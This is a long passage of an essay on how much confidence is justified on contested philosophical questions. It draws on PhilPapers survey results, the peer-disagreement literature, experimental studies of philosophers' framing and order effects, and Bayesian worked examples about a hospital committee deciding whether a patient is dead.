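The table gives the results for six questions. Physicalism is the view that the mind is wholly physical. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, consequentialists judge acts by their results, and virtue ethicists start from good character. In Newcomb's problem, you choose between taking only a closed box and taking both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if they predicted that you would leave the open one. The teletransporter destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out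 of new matter.

| Question | 2009 | 2020, similar departments |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes 56%, no 28%, other 16% | Yes 60%, no 26%, other 14% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Deontology 26%, consequentialism 24%, virtue ethics 18%, other 32% | Deontology 23%, consequentialism 21%, virtue ethics 18%, other 38% |
| Is the mind wholly physical? | Yes 57%, no 27%, other 16% | Yes 57%, no 26%, other 17% |
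| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychology 34%, biology 17%, some further fact 12%, other 37% | Psychology 37%, biology 15%, some further fact 12%, other 36% |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes 31%, one box 21%, other 47% | Both boxes 31%, one box 20%, other 49% |
| Would you survive the teletransporter? | Yes 36%, no 31%, other 33% | Yes 36%, no 34%, other 30% |

Some of these questions directly affect decisions. If psychology makes someone the same person over time, the hospital's patient probably no longer exists. If biology does, the committee still has to decide whether this organism is alive. A survey question added in 2020 was about which groups include conscious members, which matters for fishing and farming. About 65% of those who answered included fish, and 35% included flies.

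Support for the leading answer to each of the six questions changed by less than four percentage points in eleven years. Even if the respondents were random samples, chance could produce a difference of four or five points, so the surveys are consistent with no real change on any of the questions. If the rise in moral realism was real and continued at the same rate, support would reach 90% in about 2115. Among people who answered both surveys, most views had a net gain or loss of less than two points, although people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out.

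Small changes to a questionnaire can shift philosophers' answers more than a decade of philosophy does. Surveys in 2009 and 2020 asked whether someone should divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. Among respondents who took a side, the share who would divert the trolley fell from about 90% to 85%. But the 2020 survey added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and that share differed by nearly twelve points depending on which question respondents saw first. Adding the footbridge question could therefore explain the whole fall.

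The answers offered also affect the result. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the surveys, accept a common complaint that the options often overlapped or left out possible views. Many respondents who chose "other" had a view that was not on the list.

A survey of one profession has other limits. It counts supporters but doesn't measure how good their reasons are, so a change could come from hiring as easily as from a better argument. About 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side in 2020 were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, but many philosophers of religion may have chosen the subject because they already believed in God. Most respondents were trained in the English-speaking analytic tradition. The figures also combine philosophers who lean towards an answer with those who are certain of it. PhilPapers lists the 2020 survey as its most recent,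 so the figures don't cover any changes since then.

### Three questions that closed or nearly closed

Around 450 BC, Zeno of Elea argued that motion is impossible because a runner trying to reach the end of a track must cover half of it, then half of what is left, and so on without end. Nearly 2,300 years later, in the early nineteenth century, mathematicians exactly defined the sum of an endless series. On their definition, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … equals 1, so infinitely many stages fit into a finite distance and a finite time. Most people regard the paradox as solved, though Rapaport points out that the solution fits our view of the world and might not have satisfied Zeno.

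In the early 1920s Hilbert called for a proof, using only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that mathematics is free of contradictions. In 1931 Gödel proved that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians and philosophers took this to rule out Hilbert's plan in its original form, about ten years after he proposed it. The question was settled quickly because Hilbert had defined success precisely enough for a theorem to show it was impossible.

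The ethics of slavery took much longer. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and he reported that others thought all slavery unjust. Serious defences of slavery continued into the nineteenth century, until governments abolished it across the Americas, ending with Brazil in 1888. Hardly any philosopher defends it now. Chalmers suggests that philosophers followed society as a whole in coming to agree that all people are equal. Enslaved people who rebelled, religious campaigners and armies probably did more to settle the question than philosophical papers did. In the more than two thousand years before it was settled, every government that permitted slavery was already acting on an answer.

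Even a standard example of a closed question may be less settled than its reputation suggests. Philosophers often say that nearly all of them accept Gettier's refutation of knowledge as justified true belief. Yet in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered the question about the best analysis of knowledge chose justified true belief.

### The chance of an answer within ten years

Russell's book allows a rough estimate, because he chose his problems before anyone could know which would be settled. Suppose it contains ten big questions and none was settled in the following century. That makes 100 question-decades without a settlement. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that an event that has not happened yet still gets some chance. It gives (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1% per question per decade. If the true rate were 3%, there would be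 about a one in twenty chance that none was settled, so the rate could be a little higher than 1% but is unlikely to be much above 3%.

If mathematicians clearly solved ten of Hilbert's 23 problems in about 115 years, each open problem had roughly a 5% chance of being solved in any given decade. So even in mathematics, where people agree on how to check an answer, a particular hard problem would usually not have been solved in time for a decision due within ten years.

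Another method uses only the question's age. It assumes that the question will eventually be settled and that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the time it is open. If the question has been open for *a* years, the chance that it will be settled within the next ten is then 10 ÷ (*a* + 10). That is about 3% for a question 300 years old, which roughly agrees with Russell's list, and about 14% for one 60 years old.

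A committee could reasonably start by putting the chance of settling a question before the decision is due at about 2% for a big question open for centuries, and about 10% for a narrower one open for a few decades. It should raise that estimate if someone has stated the question precisely enough for a proof or counterexample to decide it, or if a science has begun to produce relevant data. It should lower the estimate if the question may have no answer, since the age formula assumes it has one.

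These figures are weak. The number of questions in Russell's book depends on how a reader divides them up, and the decades are not independent trials, because the same methods failed on several questions at once. The age of a question is also uncertain. The formula gives about 15% if the hospital's question began in 1968, when a Harvard committee proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death, but 0.4% if it is the same question about death that Plato discussed. Stoljar and his critics disagree about this kind of choice.

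The estimate also depends on future inquirers being much like past ones. Chalmers considers the possibility that people are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions but that enhanced humans or more capable artificial minds might be. The record since 1912 is weak evidence of how quickly such minds would work. The figures also do not measure the chance of a correct answer by the deadline, because philosophers can agree for a while on something false.

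## How much confidence is justified when experts disagree

A committee that can't expect its question to be settled in time can still consult experts, but they will often disagree, which limits how accurate they can be as a group. If 45% of specialists accept one answer, 35% another and 20% a third, and at most one of the answers can be true, then at most 45% of the specialists are right. Fewer are right if the truth is one of the less popular answers or something nobody has proposed.

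Individual specialists can be right more often than the group. Across many questions that split like this, one specialist in ten could be right 90% of the time if the other nine averaged no more than 40%. But anyone who claims to be in the best tenth needs a reason that the other specialists couldn't give just as sincerely. The PhilPapers surveys found that splits of this size are normal for philosophy's best-known questions.

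### Calculating what a disagreement is worth

Suppose two philosophers advise the hospital committee. One says the patient is dead, and the other says the patient is alive. Before hearing them, the committee thought the two answers equally likely. Each adviser is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and one adviser's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

If the patient is dead, the first adviser is right and the second is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the patient is alive, the first is wrong and the second is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Because the committee began with even odds, Bayes' rule divides the first figure by the sum of the two:

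P(dead) = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16) = 50%

The advisers' opinions cancel out, leaving the person they advise at 50%. The same calculation applies to the advisers, so each of them should also end at 50% if they accept its assumptions.

Now suppose the first adviser is right 90% of the time and the second 80%. The chance that only the first is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they disagree, the first is therefore right with probability 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%. Disagreement from a slightly less reliable adviser lowers the justified confidence in the first adviser's answer by 21 percentage points, from 90%.

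Agreement between independent judges is very strong evidence. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and give the same answer, the justified credence in that answer is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With many judges, the same method gives absurd results. Suppose 1,000 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, and 520 choose "dead" while 480 choose "alive". Each vote for "dead" multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for "alive" divides them by 1.5. The 40 extra votes for "dead" give it odds of 1.5^40, or about 11 million to one, even though the judges split almost evenly.

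If 1,000 judges were each 60% accurate and made their errors independently, about 600 would choose the correct answer, and hardly ever fewer than 550. A split of 520 to 480 is therefore good evidence that the judges are less accurate than that or that their errors are not independent. Philosophers who had the same teachers and learned from the same examples tend to make the same mistakes.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always errs together. If each of *n* judges has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. For *m* independent judges it is σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

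*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 judges and a ρ of 0.2, this is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about five.

| Correlation between errors | 20 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, its effective size approaches 1 ÷ ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, the whole profession's opinion is worth little more than that of twenty people. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. Still, it gives a more believable answer about the 1,000 judges. If they count as five, the surplus for "dead" is 0.2 of a vote, which gives odds of 1.5^0.2 and a credence of about 52%.

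Nobody can measure ρ for opinions about the nature of death, because that would require knowing which of the philosophers' opinions are mistaken. A committee has to try several values of ρ and see how much the result changes.

### Whether to move towards the other side

These calculations use an estimate of each person's reliability that is fixed before examining the dispute. Philosophers who write about peer disagreement (disagreement between people who are about equally able and well informed) are divided over whether this is the right method.

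Conciliationism is the view that people should usually move towards the opinions of those they had reason to regard as equals. Adam Elga defends it in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that when an adviser disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given beforehand to being right if the two of you disagreed. With an equally reliable adviser, that is 50%. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill equally and each work out the share in their heads. They have been equally good at this in the past, but tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, although one of them may have done the sum perfectly.

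Christensen adds that the diners must judge each other's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. The one who calculated a share of $43 can't use that answer to dismiss the friend's $45 as a mistake, because the friend could dismiss $43 the same way. But either could discount the other's answer if the other had drunk a bottle of wine or proposed a share larger than the whole bill.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference leaves out the evidence the two people were judging. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he argues that a person's credence should depend both on that evidence and on what the disagreement shows about how well each of them judged it. If one person read the evidence correctly and the other badly misread it, splitting the difference would give them the same credence and make them equally reasonable. Kelly thinks the first person may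 often stay closer to their original credence. Philosophers call views that allow this "steadfast".

On Kelly's view, two people whose situations feel the same from the inside may be justified in very different credences. The hospital's surgeon is wrong, but he can answer every objection he knows of, so he would naturally conclude that he, and not his critics, read the evidence correctly. This doesn't refute Kelly, because he is describing what makes a belief reasonable, not a test that everyone can apply. But his view gives little help to a committee that has to choose between the surgeon and his critics. If its members can't assess the arguments themselves, most of their evidence is about the people making them, and the two theories then recommend nearly the same credence.

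Elga points out that conciliationism has its own gap when people disagree about many connected questions. People who disagree about abortion, for example, often also disagree about whether there are souls and what makes something a person. If one of them sets aside abortion itself and asks how reliable the other is on such matters, the other will seem wrong about nearly all of them. She then has no reason to regard that person as a peer, so she needn't change her confidence. This means conciliationists don't have to give up every controversial belief, but it also means that the more two people disagree, the less they need to listen to each other. A committee can partly avoid this problem by judging its advisers on things both sides accept, such as how well each can state the opposing case and how often each has noticed their own mistakes.

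### Philosophy as a case of disagreement

Several philosophers have applied these ideas to their own profession. Hilary Kornblith, in *Belief in the Face of Controversy* (2010), argues that philosophers should suspend judgement on many of the questions they debate. Mathematicians have a record of coming to agree about proofs, so a mathematician's conviction that a proof works has some value as evidence, but philosophers have no such record on their big questions. Bryan Frances uses the term "epistemic renegades" for people who keep a belief despite knowing that many of their superiors on the topic disagree, and despite having no special reason to think those superiors are mistaken. He doubts that their position is reasonable. Sanford Goldberg stresses that disagreement in philosophy is systematic. It has lasted a long time and extends across whole sets of connected claims, so neither side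 can explain it as a slip like the one in the restaurant.

One objection to conciliationism is that able philosophers reject it, so by their own advice its defenders should become less confident in it. This is a real difficulty for the theory, but it doesn't restore anyone's original confidence. Suppose a committee member gives 60% credence to conciliationism, on which she should be 50% sure that the patient is dead, and 40% to a steadfast view, on which she may be 90% sure. Averaging the two recommendations, weighted by her credence in each view, gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66%. Averaging is only one way to handle such doubts, but any sensible method would leave her well short of 90%.

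A more promising reply is that the other side may be making a predictable error. Its disagreement would then be weak evidence, because it would have disagreed whether or not it was right. Suppose a patient's warm skin and beating heart influence the surgeon, so that he would call 90% of living patients alive, but also 70% of dead ones. His opinion that this patient is alive multiplies the odds of death by 0.7 ÷ 0.9. A critic who is right 80% of the time and thinks the patient is dead starts with odds of four to one. The surgeon's opinion lowers them to about three to one, so she can still be about 76% confident that the patient is dead.

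The calculation is sound, but the surgeon can explain away his critics' view in the same way. He may think they call the patient dead because other patients need the organs. The two explanations can't both justify ignoring the other side. The critic's explanation would deserve weight if she could have used evidence the surgeon accepts to predict his error before she knew his answer. For example, a test might show that he gives different verdicts on identical patients depending on whether someone describes their skin as warm or cold. An explanation she thought of only after hearing him disagree would deserve much less weight.

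Zach Barnett, in *Philosophy without Belief* (2019), accepts that disagreement often makes philosophical belief unreasonable but denies that philosophers should therefore stop defending their views. They can defend the view they would favour if they set the disagreement aside, without believing it all things considered. He compares this to a team that solves logic problems by voting. If five members are each right 75% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If four members copy the first to vote, that falls to 75%. Each member helps the team by voting for the answer their own reasoning favours, even after the earlier votes have convinced them it is probably wrong.

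Goldberg similarly allows philosophers to defend a position they think is worth defending without believing it. If many philosophers do this, a committee shouldn't read a forceful journal article as a statement of how confident its author is. It should ask an adviser which answer their own reasoning favours, and then how likely they think that answer is once they account for everyone who disagrees. The first reply helps when the committee is counting independent opinions, because the second already reflects the disagreement and would count it twice.

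### When there may be no fact to disagree about

All these calculations assume that one of the answers is correct. But there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even for someone who has counted every hair. Philosophers call this indeterminacy. It differs from uncertainty about a fact someone doesn't know, such as whether the number of hairs on the patient's head is odd. "Dead" may also be indeterminate when only the brain has stopped, if the way people used the word before ventilators doesn't determine whether it applies.

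Being unsure of a fact can feel like facing a question that has no determinate answer, since in both cases a person finds something to say on each side and can't settle the matter. More inquiry can reduce uncertainty about a fact, but if the question is indeterminate, inquiry can only show that it is. The committee would then be choosing how to use a word or which rule to adopt, and it could reasonably look for an option that is clear, fair and consistent with how the hospital treats other patients.

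People can also be undecided about their own aims. A committee member who can't choose between respecting the body's remaining functions and respecting the person who has gone may have no false belief that an expert could correct. She may have to decide which matters more to her, and it would be a mistake to treat her indecision as a 50% chance that each answer is true.

To distinguish these possibilities, a committee can assign a separate credence to indeterminacy. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that nothing settles whether the patient is dead, and that if something does settle it, "dead" is 60% likely. Its credences are then 42% that the patient is dead, 28% that the patient is alive and 30% that there is no fact. The 42% doesn't imply that the patient is probably alive.

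Long disagreement is only weak evidence that a question has no answer, because people can disagree for centuries about a hard question that has one. It is stronger evidence if the two sides agree about everything a patient's body can and can't do and about what the staff should do next, but still disagree about which word describes the patient's condition. If they disagree about whether surgeons may operate, a committee should estimate separately whether that question has an answer. The claim that a question has no answer is also philosophical, and experts disagree about it too.

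### Whether training makes philosophers' verdicts reliable

The accuracy figures of 80% and 90% were invented. To use real experts this way, a committee needs some evidence that philosophical training makes people more accurate.

Philosophers often test a theory against an imagined case and treat their immediate verdict, or intuition, as evidence. In the early 2000s researchers began to find that the intuitions of people without philosophical training depended on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the questions. Many philosophers replied that their own training protects them from such effects. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, describes the comparison behind this reply, which is that untrained people's mistakes in physics or mathematics don't cast doubt on those fields, so their mistakes in philosophy shouldn't cast doubt on philosophy either.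 Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's, not merely different.

Researchers can test part of how reliable experts are without knowing the right answers. If the order of two questions makes no moral difference, a reliable judge should give the same answers in either order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some cases were versions of the trolley problem. Others compared harming someone with failing to help, or compared two equally reckless people, only one of whom happens to cause a death. The order affected the answers of all three groups to a similar degree.

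The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers said they accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. After seeing the cases in one order, 62% of the philosophers endorsed it, compared with 46% after the other order.

The pair then looked for conditions that would remove the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

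Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the trolley (a runaway boxcar in this study) was 3.2 when people saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it after a case of pushing a man, or dropping him through a trapdoor, into the boxcar's path. Psychologists would call this difference of 0.62 standard deviations moderate. The share of participants who rated the diversion and the push as equally bad was 24% when the diversion came first and 45% when the push did.

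These figures combine philosophers with the other academics, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between the groups in the size of the effect. The defence should apply best to philosophy professors who specialise in ethics. Among them, the share who rated the two cases as equally bad varied from 26% to 56% depending on the order, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference between the two groups of philosophers could be due to chance, but these figures provide no evidence that specialists are less affected by the order.

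The same participants also answered questions that worded a choice in different ways. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials adopt one of two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second would have a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved", while others read the same outcomes as how many would "die". On their first question of this kind, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read "saved" and 79% when they read "die". For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

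Averaged over the two wordings, about 56% of the philosophers chose the gamble and 44% the certain programme. If one programme was the right choice under both wordings, at most about 56% of their answers were right. But the two programmes save the same number of people on average, so someone who thinks them equally good could let the wording decide without making a moral mistake. The result may therefore exaggerate how often philosophers go wrong when the reasons clearly favour one side.

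The philosophers may also have read the words differently. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme a better choice under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect when it appeared in the second question, but answers to that question were much closer to an even split.

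Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they spent on the boxcar cases, from 49 to 98 seconds for the first one, but didn't reduce the order effect. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, or who reported having a settled opinion about it, were no less affected by order than the rest. An earlier finding that order influenced philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. This time 59% endorsed it in one order and 62% in the other, too small a difference to show an influence.

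### What later studies changed

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. In one case, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated whether he should act when the result was described as the swimmers "being saved", and others when it was described as the fisherman "being killed".

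With all five cases combined, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the individual cases, the wording clearly influenced philosophers only in a version of the disease problem, while it also influenced laypeople in the shark case.

The shark result is weak evidence of a genuine advantage for philosophers, though Horvath and Wiegmann take it as one. Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, because the two results may fall just on either side of the usual threshold. Wiegmann also acknowledged in a discussion of the study that they had not corrected for testing several effects at once, and that the shark result would not survive such a correction. The evidence better supports their more cautious conclusion that philosophers may resist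 some distortions and not others, and that nobody can tell which without running the experiments.

Other research suggests that intuitions are much steadier than the early experiments implied. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reviews attempts to repeat those experiments, mostly with non-philosophers. A few small studies had suggested that disgusting smells or drinks made people's moral judgements harsher. The effect disappeared when other researchers combined 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A repeat study with 1,626 participants also failed to find that the order in which people read cases affected their judgements about knowledge.

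Knobe concludes that the order effect in the trolley problem is real but narrow. Thinking about the push changes what people say about diverting the trolley, while thinking about the diversion has little or no effect on what they say about the push. One explanation is that the push forces people to pay attention to the man who dies, which then makes them think more about the similar victim on the sidetrack. If so, seeing the push first could improve their judgement of the diversion by drawing attention to something relevant. The experiments can't show which order produces the better answer.

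Knobe's review also shows why a stable opinion isn't enough to justify confidence. In a large study across many cultures, 47% of participants thought someone could have free will in a world where earlier events determine everything, and 53% thought not. The proportions were similar in every region. If the question has a correct answer, about half the participants were wrong, however stable their opinions were. Of those who did best on a test of resisting tempting but false answers, 63% denied free will in such a world, compared with 42% of those who did worst. This gives a committee some reason to favour the view most of the best scorers held, but they were still far from unanimous.

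*Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) interprets framing effects as conflicts between stable intuitions. A person may feel that the certain programme is right when they read about lives saved, that the gamble is right when they read about deaths, and that the right choice can't depend on the wording. At least one of these intuitions must be false, but each may stay with the person for life, as an optical illusion does even after someone has explained it. This would explain why reflection helped so little in the 2015 experiment.

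Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call an earlier version of Knobe's general picture "seriously mistaken". Stephen Downes, who writes on education, quotes their count of 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences between groups. Knobe replies that many of these studies concern personality or style of thinking rather than culture, age or gender. But differences in personality are just as troubling for someone choosing advisers. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested philosophers with verified expertise on free will and found that their judgements still varied with personality. A panel of experts could therefore lean one way because the subject attracts people with certain personalities.

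The expertise defence still holds in part. People in the experiments gave their verdicts within a couple of minutes, whereas philosophers spend years revising a published view in response to objections. Schwitzgebel and Cushman do not expect the order of the cases to change the minds of leading writers on the trolley problem, although they have found no evidence that any level of expertise prevents this. Earlier studies they cite found that philosophers did better than comparison groups on problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments. A committee therefore has good reason to trust philosophers to find the hidden premise in an argument or work out what a theory implies, but much less reason to trust a philosopher's immediate sense that the patient is dead over a nurse's.

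### Why nobody can score the experts

Weather forecasters often measure their reliability with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the credence and *o* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A credence of 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, and lower scores are better. The score can't be calculated without a known outcome. *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020) makes a similar point about recognising experts: we can see whether a chess player wins or a mathematician solves a problem, but hard moral questions may have no such definite outcome.

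Inconsistency can still show that someone has made a mistake. The hospital's chaplain felt certain both times she changed her mind. At most two of the three opinions she has held can have been right, so she has been right no more than 67% of the time when she felt certain. Her current credence of 60% fits that record well.

A committee can collect such evidence in an afternoon. If an adviser is 80% sure that the patient is dead when the description begins with the brain, and 50% sure when it begins with the heartbeat, the two credences differ by 30 points, so they miss whatever credence the evidence supports by at least 15 points on average. However, consistency alone proves little, because the nurse who trusted her lecturer would give the same credence under both descriptions.

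Advisers could also practise on questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether an argument is valid or how a court will rule. If someone is right only 70% of the time when they feel 95% sure about these, they have probably been overconfident about death as well. A good score is harder to interpret, because skill at checking arguments may not carry over to choosing their premises.

### Setting a range

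Since no single figure is defensible, a committee should work with a range of credences. It can set one as follows:

1. State the rival answers so that no two can both be true, and set aside some credence for there being no fact and for answers that nobody has proposed.
2. Ask each adviser privately which answer their own reasoning favours, before they hear from the others.
3. Choose high and low values for the advisers' accuracy and for the correlation between their errors, without looking at which side each adviser is on.
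4. Calculate a credence for each combination of values.
5. Repeat the questions with a different wording and order, and widen the range if the answers change.

Suppose the hospital consults 20 advisers, and 13 think the patient is dead while 7 think the patient is alive. The committee starts from even odds. It estimates that each adviser is right 60% to 70% of the time and that the correlation between their errors is 0.2 to 0.5. The first row of the table shows what would follow if the errors were independent.

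| Correlation between errors | Credence in "dead" if advisers are 60% accurate | Credence in "dead" if advisers are 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% |

The figures use the same method as before. At a correlation of 0.2, the 20 advisers count as about 4.2 independent ones. With 65% of them saying "dead" and 35% disagreeing, the surplus for "dead" is 30% of that number, or about 1.25 votes. If each adviser is 60% accurate, each vote multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the surplus gives odds of 1.5^1.25, or about 1.66 to one, which is a credence of 62%. Treating the advisers as independent would make the committee far too confident, and that assumption matters more here than whether they are 60% or 70% accurate.

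The table covers only the case where one of the two answers is correct. If the committee sets aside 10% to 30% for other possibilities, its credence that the patient is dead ranges from about 39% (0.7 × 56%) to 67% (0.9 × 74%). If three advisers switch to "alive" when the description begins with the heartbeat, the vote is tied under that wording and the lower end of the range falls to 35% (0.7 × 50%).

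A range this wide may be enough to act on. If the staff would remove organs only when they were at least 95% sure the patient was dead, every value in the range is too low, and the committee would gain nothing by asking another twenty philosophers whose errors were equally correlated.

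## How schools become overconfident, polarise and neglect questions

Philosophers' errors are correlated partly because philosophers work in schools. A school is a group of thinkers who share an answer or a method and who train, cite and reward one another. Its members can become much more confident than their evidence justifies, even if all of them are honest and careful. So a committee that takes advice from a school needs signs, visible to outsiders, of where the school's confidence came from.

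### Refutations that leave the theory standing

Dai's *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* takes its title from a rule in cryptography and opens with a story about it. As an intern at a large software company, Dai had to review a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should look random to anyone without its secret key. An employee in another department had invented it for a product, ignoring the usual advice to use an established algorithm. Dai had never broken such a generator but quickly found a way to predict its future output from its past output. The inventor abandoned it for an established one.

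The attack ended the argument because both sides agreed on what failure would look like, and anyone could run the attack and see it work. Dai thinks that experiences like this teach cryptographers to distrust their own confidence, and that philosophers rarely have them. A critic of a philosophical theory can usually show only that it has a strange consequence, and a defender can always accept that consequence, as the surgeon's critics could.

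Biting a bullet should still cost the defender some confidence. Suppose one of the surgeon's critics on the hospital committee is 80% sure that anyone who has permanently lost the capacity for consciousness is dead. She also thinks it only 10% likely that a patient who will never wake but breathes unaided is dead, and she has not noticed that the two claims are connected. If she treats them as independent, her credences are:

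- theory true and breathing patient dead: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- theory true and breathing patient alive: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- theory false and breathing patient dead: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- theory false and breathing patient alive: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The surgeon then points out that her theory makes the second combination impossible. The probabilities of the other three add up to 0.28, so her credence in the theory should fall to 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or about 29%. She could stay at 80% only if she had already been certain that the breathing patient would be dead if the theory were true.

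An outsider can ask members of a school which consequence of their theory they find hardest to accept, and how much their confidence fell when they first learned of it. If they can list a dozen such consequences but none ever made them less confident, they are probably overconfident.

One of Dai's readers remarked that people often admire those who bite bullets because they seem unswayed by emotion, although intuitions are a large part of the evidence in ethics. Another had seen people defend their first intuitions just as overconfidently. The calculation applies to them too, since someone who finds that an intuition conflicts with a plausible theory should become less sure of the intuition, even if they keep it.

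Other readers objected to the comparison with cryptography. The inventor of the generator could instead use algorithms that had survived years of attempts to break them, but no well-studied theory of metaethics is free of known problems. When someone asked for a "standard library" of philosophy, another reader replied that there is only a collection of mutually exclusive ideas, at most one of which is correct. Another objection was that the rule suits engineers but not researchers, who would never produce a new algorithm if they all obeyed it.

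Dai's distinction between inventing a theory and staking something on it answers the objection about researchers, but it is less helpful to people with a deadline. An engineer who gives up his own design can use the standard one, whereas a committee that rejects every contested account of death has none left. One reader also predicted that people who took the advice would go along with those around them. If so, they would make fewer eccentric mistakes and more shared ones, which are harder for an outsider to notice.

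### Careers, identities and who joins

A school's members may also have a lot to lose if its answer is wrong. Dai describes how this could happen to people now organising to work on problems such as AI welfare and manipulation by AI. If the organisers don't say early on that these problems may be unsolvable in the time available, they may create a group whose identities, livelihoods and status depend on having promising solutions. Those people might later resist the conclusion that no solution will arrive in time, and therefore also resist Dai's case for a long pause in AI development.

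A school can become overconfident without anyone being dishonest. A founder raises money by describing an approach and hires people who find it promising. They build their reputations on it, and after five years they are the recognised experts on whether it is working. An official who then asks them whether they will finish by the deadline is asking people who would lose their jobs if the answer were no.

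This is a forecast, and one reader thought it hardly mattered because governments would not agree to a long pause regardless of what these people had invested in. Dai's history is slightly better evidence that such incentives influence people's judgement. Dai disagreed with some founding ideas of AI safety research but now suspects that personal benefit may have softened the criticism. The field's founders treated decision theory, the study of rational choice, as centrally important, and Dai was already interested in it.

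An outsider can check whether a school's members could report failure and keep their positions, although incentives against reporting failure don't show that the school's answer is wrong. It is a good sign if an organisation has written down in advance what result would make it abandon its approach, and a better one if it has ever abandoned an approach because of such a result.

Members of a school can also share an opinion before they do any work in it. Philosophers of religion may be an example. Among respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey who took a side on whether God exists, the odds of being a theist were 78 to 22 for philosophers of religion and 17 to 83 for other philosophers, a ratio of about 17. If theists were roughly 17 times as likely as non-theists to take up the subject, selection would explain the entire gap. That is plausible, because few atheists want to spend a career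 on arguments about a being they think doesn't exist. But the specialists also know the arguments best, and the survey results would look the same if those arguments had persuaded them.

A committee can distinguish these explanations by asking specialists what they believed before they started studying the subject. If 75 out of 100 were theists then and 78 are now, their expertise has barely changed the total. If 20 were theists then and 78 are now, something in the subject changed many of their minds, though colleagues may have influenced them as well as arguments. The committee should also ask about people who left, since those who lose interest in a school's answer tend to move to another topic.

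Selection may make critics of the usual definition of death unusually common among specialists on the question, including the hospital's advisers. A philosopher who finds the definition satisfactory has little reason to write about it for thirty years.

### When everyone agrees too soon

Philosophers of science use computer simulations to study how groups reach agreement. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with an example small enough to work out by hand. Four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. Their credences that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

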